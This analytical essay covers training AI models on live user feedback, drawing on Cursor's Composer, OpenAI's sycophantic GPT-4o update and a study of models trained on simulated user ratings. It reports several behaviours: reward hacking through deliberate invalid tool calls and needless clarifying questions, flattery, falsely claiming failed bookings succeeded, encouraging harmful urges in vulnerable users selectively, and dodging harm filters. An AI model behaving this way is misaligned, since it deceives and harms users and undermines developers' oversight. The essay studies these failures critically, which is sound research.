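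Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explained the limits of live training in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Users abandon a bad model and then provide no feedback, so the model has to be good before live training can begin. Insisting on fresh data also leaves the training machines idle for long periods. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so each attempt can be judged relative to the others, but a live user sees only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, added that a strange response in a simulation wastes only computing time, while in the product it reaches a customer.

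### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

During live training, Composer twice found a way to raise its reward without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking.

Composer calls tools, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

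A model could learn a behaviour from examples that the developer threw away. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not explain how, but policy gradients offer a possible mechanism. Suppose Composer makes an honest attempt at some hard task 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. The honest attempts mostly fail, so training lowers their probability. Training never lowers the probability of a broken call, because those examples are discarded. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so broken calls become more common even though they never earn a reward.

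The second problem was that Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

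Both problems arose because Cursor had accidentally given Composer a safe option that could never score badly. Tab also has a safe option, which is to show no suggestion, but Cursor deliberately chose the reward for it and set the threshold at which it scores better than showing one.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Unlike preference labels, Cursor's data contain no comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. An edit that a user keeps may be excellent, adequate or unread, and a rejection may only mean that the task was difficult. Larger batches don't correct the error that arises when users regularly keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

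Behaviour has an advantage over ratings because a programmer who keeps an edit has to work with the result, so the choice matters more to them than clicking a thumbs-up. Behaviour also comes from people with real work to do, whereas a hired rater may judge a response to a problem they don't have.

Nie and colleagues tried to predict five user reactions to Meta's social chatbots, including a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of whether the user continued the conversation were reliable enough to use. They found the user data noisy even after extensive filtering, and they say how to use it effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

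### Did Cursor continue?

Cassano said that real-time RL was still running for Composer 2, with a new version every few hours. Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle but expected to lengthen it later, as the model took on longer tasks.

After that, there is no public evidence of real-time RL at Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, does not mention it. The post describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and a method that inserts a written hint where the model made a mistake, then trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering a wide range of users' interactions with code and tools, but the reinforcement learning took place in purpose-built environments.

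Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) also describe training without mentioning real-time RL. By then SpaceX owned Cursor, having completed its $60 billion purchase in August 2026, around the time The Information published *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

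None of this proves that live training stopped, because a launch announcement covers how a company built a model, and live training adjusts the model after launch. But the five-hour cycle can't be assumed to describe the current product. Grok 4.5 shows that a company can learn from its users without live training, by recording their sessions and training on them later.

The Grok 4.5 announcement also discloses a problem with CursorBench, which had helped to check Composer models before release. The training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the test, though the company could not say how large the advantage was. A developer that trains on its own product's data has to keep that data separate from its release tests.

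### GPT-4o: live feedback in a discrete release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used feedback from live users and followed an ordinary release schedule. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since introducing it in ChatGPT in May 2024, and it trained and tested each one before release.

According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

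For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.3 points below a frank one, and each of two changes adds 0.2 points in favour of flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank response 0.1 points ahead, but both together put the flattering response 0.1 points ahead, so training starts to favour flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users.

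The user test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when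 A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

A developer therefore makes two separate choices: whose reactions to learn from, and how often to update the model.

| System | Source of feedback | Form of feedback | How often the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Users | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer, March 2026 | Users | Behaviour that suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction | As often as every five hours |
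| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users, alongside other reward signals | Thumbs up or down | Five major updates in about a year |
| CharacterFlywheel | Mainly annotators | Comparisons of responses | A new version every month or two |
| Google DeepMind's continuous experiment | A simulated rater | Comparisons of responses | After every batch, with no users |

The GPT-4o fault appeared without continuous updating, so the incident is evidence about the source of feedback. Releasing the update all at once may even have made the fault easier to notice, because everyone received the changed model within about a day and could compare it with the one they had used earlier that week. If the same change had arrived in small steps every five hours over several months, users would have had no such contrast. OpenAI also had a tested earlier version ready to restore.

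### Training on simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user ratings might do. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, and most of them also used the same model to simulate the users.

Users of a product usually rate one response rather than compare two, so the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings. This was periodic training, like the GPT-4o updates.

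They set up four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave higher ratings if the model encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
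- **Advice.** Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and were in a better mood afterwards if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, even an extreme one.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already received safety training and almost never behaved this way at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

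All the simulated users in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. As few as 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else.

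The model earns the highest ratings by encouraging only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so. If it encouraged everyone, the other 98% would mark it down, and if it encouraged nobody, it would miss the high ratings available from the 2%. Hired annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so a model trained on their labels can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. A live user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier conversations, reveal much more about that user.

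Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect with tests that average over all users. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were indistinguishable from the original model's.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data to every round, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores and so made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about successful bookings and discourage users from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

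The experiment used only simulated users, so its results depend on how the researchers programmed them. The researchers concede that their advice scenario is unrealistic. Even so, for the 2% result to hold with real users, only a small minority would have to reward harmful responses, which is plausible. The GPT-4o incident later confirmed part of the concern in a real product, but OpenAI described a general shift towards agreement, not the selective treatment of vulnerable people that Williams and colleagues found.

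### Do users expose bad behaviour or reward it?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a model in a product has to satisfy people who are trying to get something done, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

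Cassano says that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that it doesn't use with real users. Composer 2.5 produced two elaborate examples in synthetic tasks that asked it to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted implementation for the model to recover.

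But the two hacks in Composer's live training don't fit the argument very well. Cursor caught the excessive clarifying questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, and it is unclear whether any user complained. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. The simulated hacks don't fit well either, because Cursor found them with automated monitoring tools.

The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is the point in dispute. Live feedback can correct a fault only if users notice it before they react, mind it, and react in a way that affects the reward.

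| Behaviour | Do users notice in time? | Do they mind? | Probable effect of live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes immediately | Yes | Yes | Discourages it |
| Code with a hidden security flaw | Rarely | Yes, once they find out | Rewards it |
| A false claim that a booking succeeded | No | Yes, once they find out | Rewards it |
| Flattery | Sometimes | Often not | Rewards it |
| A needless question in place of an edit | Yes | Often | Discourages it only if the reward counts it |

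Learning from live users is easier for coding products than for general chatbots, because much bad code fails quickly and annoys the person who asked for it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job knows at once whether the answer was pleasant to hear, but may not learn for years whether the advice was good. Cursor's results are decent evidence that live training can improve a coding tool, but weak evidence that it would improve a chatbot's advice.

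Users who dislike a chatbot's responses can also leave, whereas hired annotators keep rating because it is their job. When users leave, the developer receives feedback from a different group of people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, describes some people who noticed sycophancy and stopped talking to the chatbot, using it only for practical tasks. Suppose 70% of users enjoy flattery and 30% dislike it. If half of those who dislike it stop having conversations, 82% of those still having conversations enjoy it. The ratings improve although nobody has changed their mind, and the developer trains the next update on feedback from a more favourable audience.

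Waiting longer for feedback would help with faults that take time to appear. Cursor expects feedback to come later anyway as Composer's tasks grow longer, because users will react less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction has the same aim. But waiting also means training on data from an older version of the model. If Cursor waited a week to see whether an edit survived, a model updated every five hours would be more than 30 versions ahead by then.

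A developer could instead train on quick reactions and check them against slower outcomes. Cursor, for example, could record what share of the edits users kept from each checkpoint needed a bug fix within a month. If users kept more edits from later checkpoints but a larger share of those edits needed fixes, training on quick reactions would be teaching the model to write code that only looks right.
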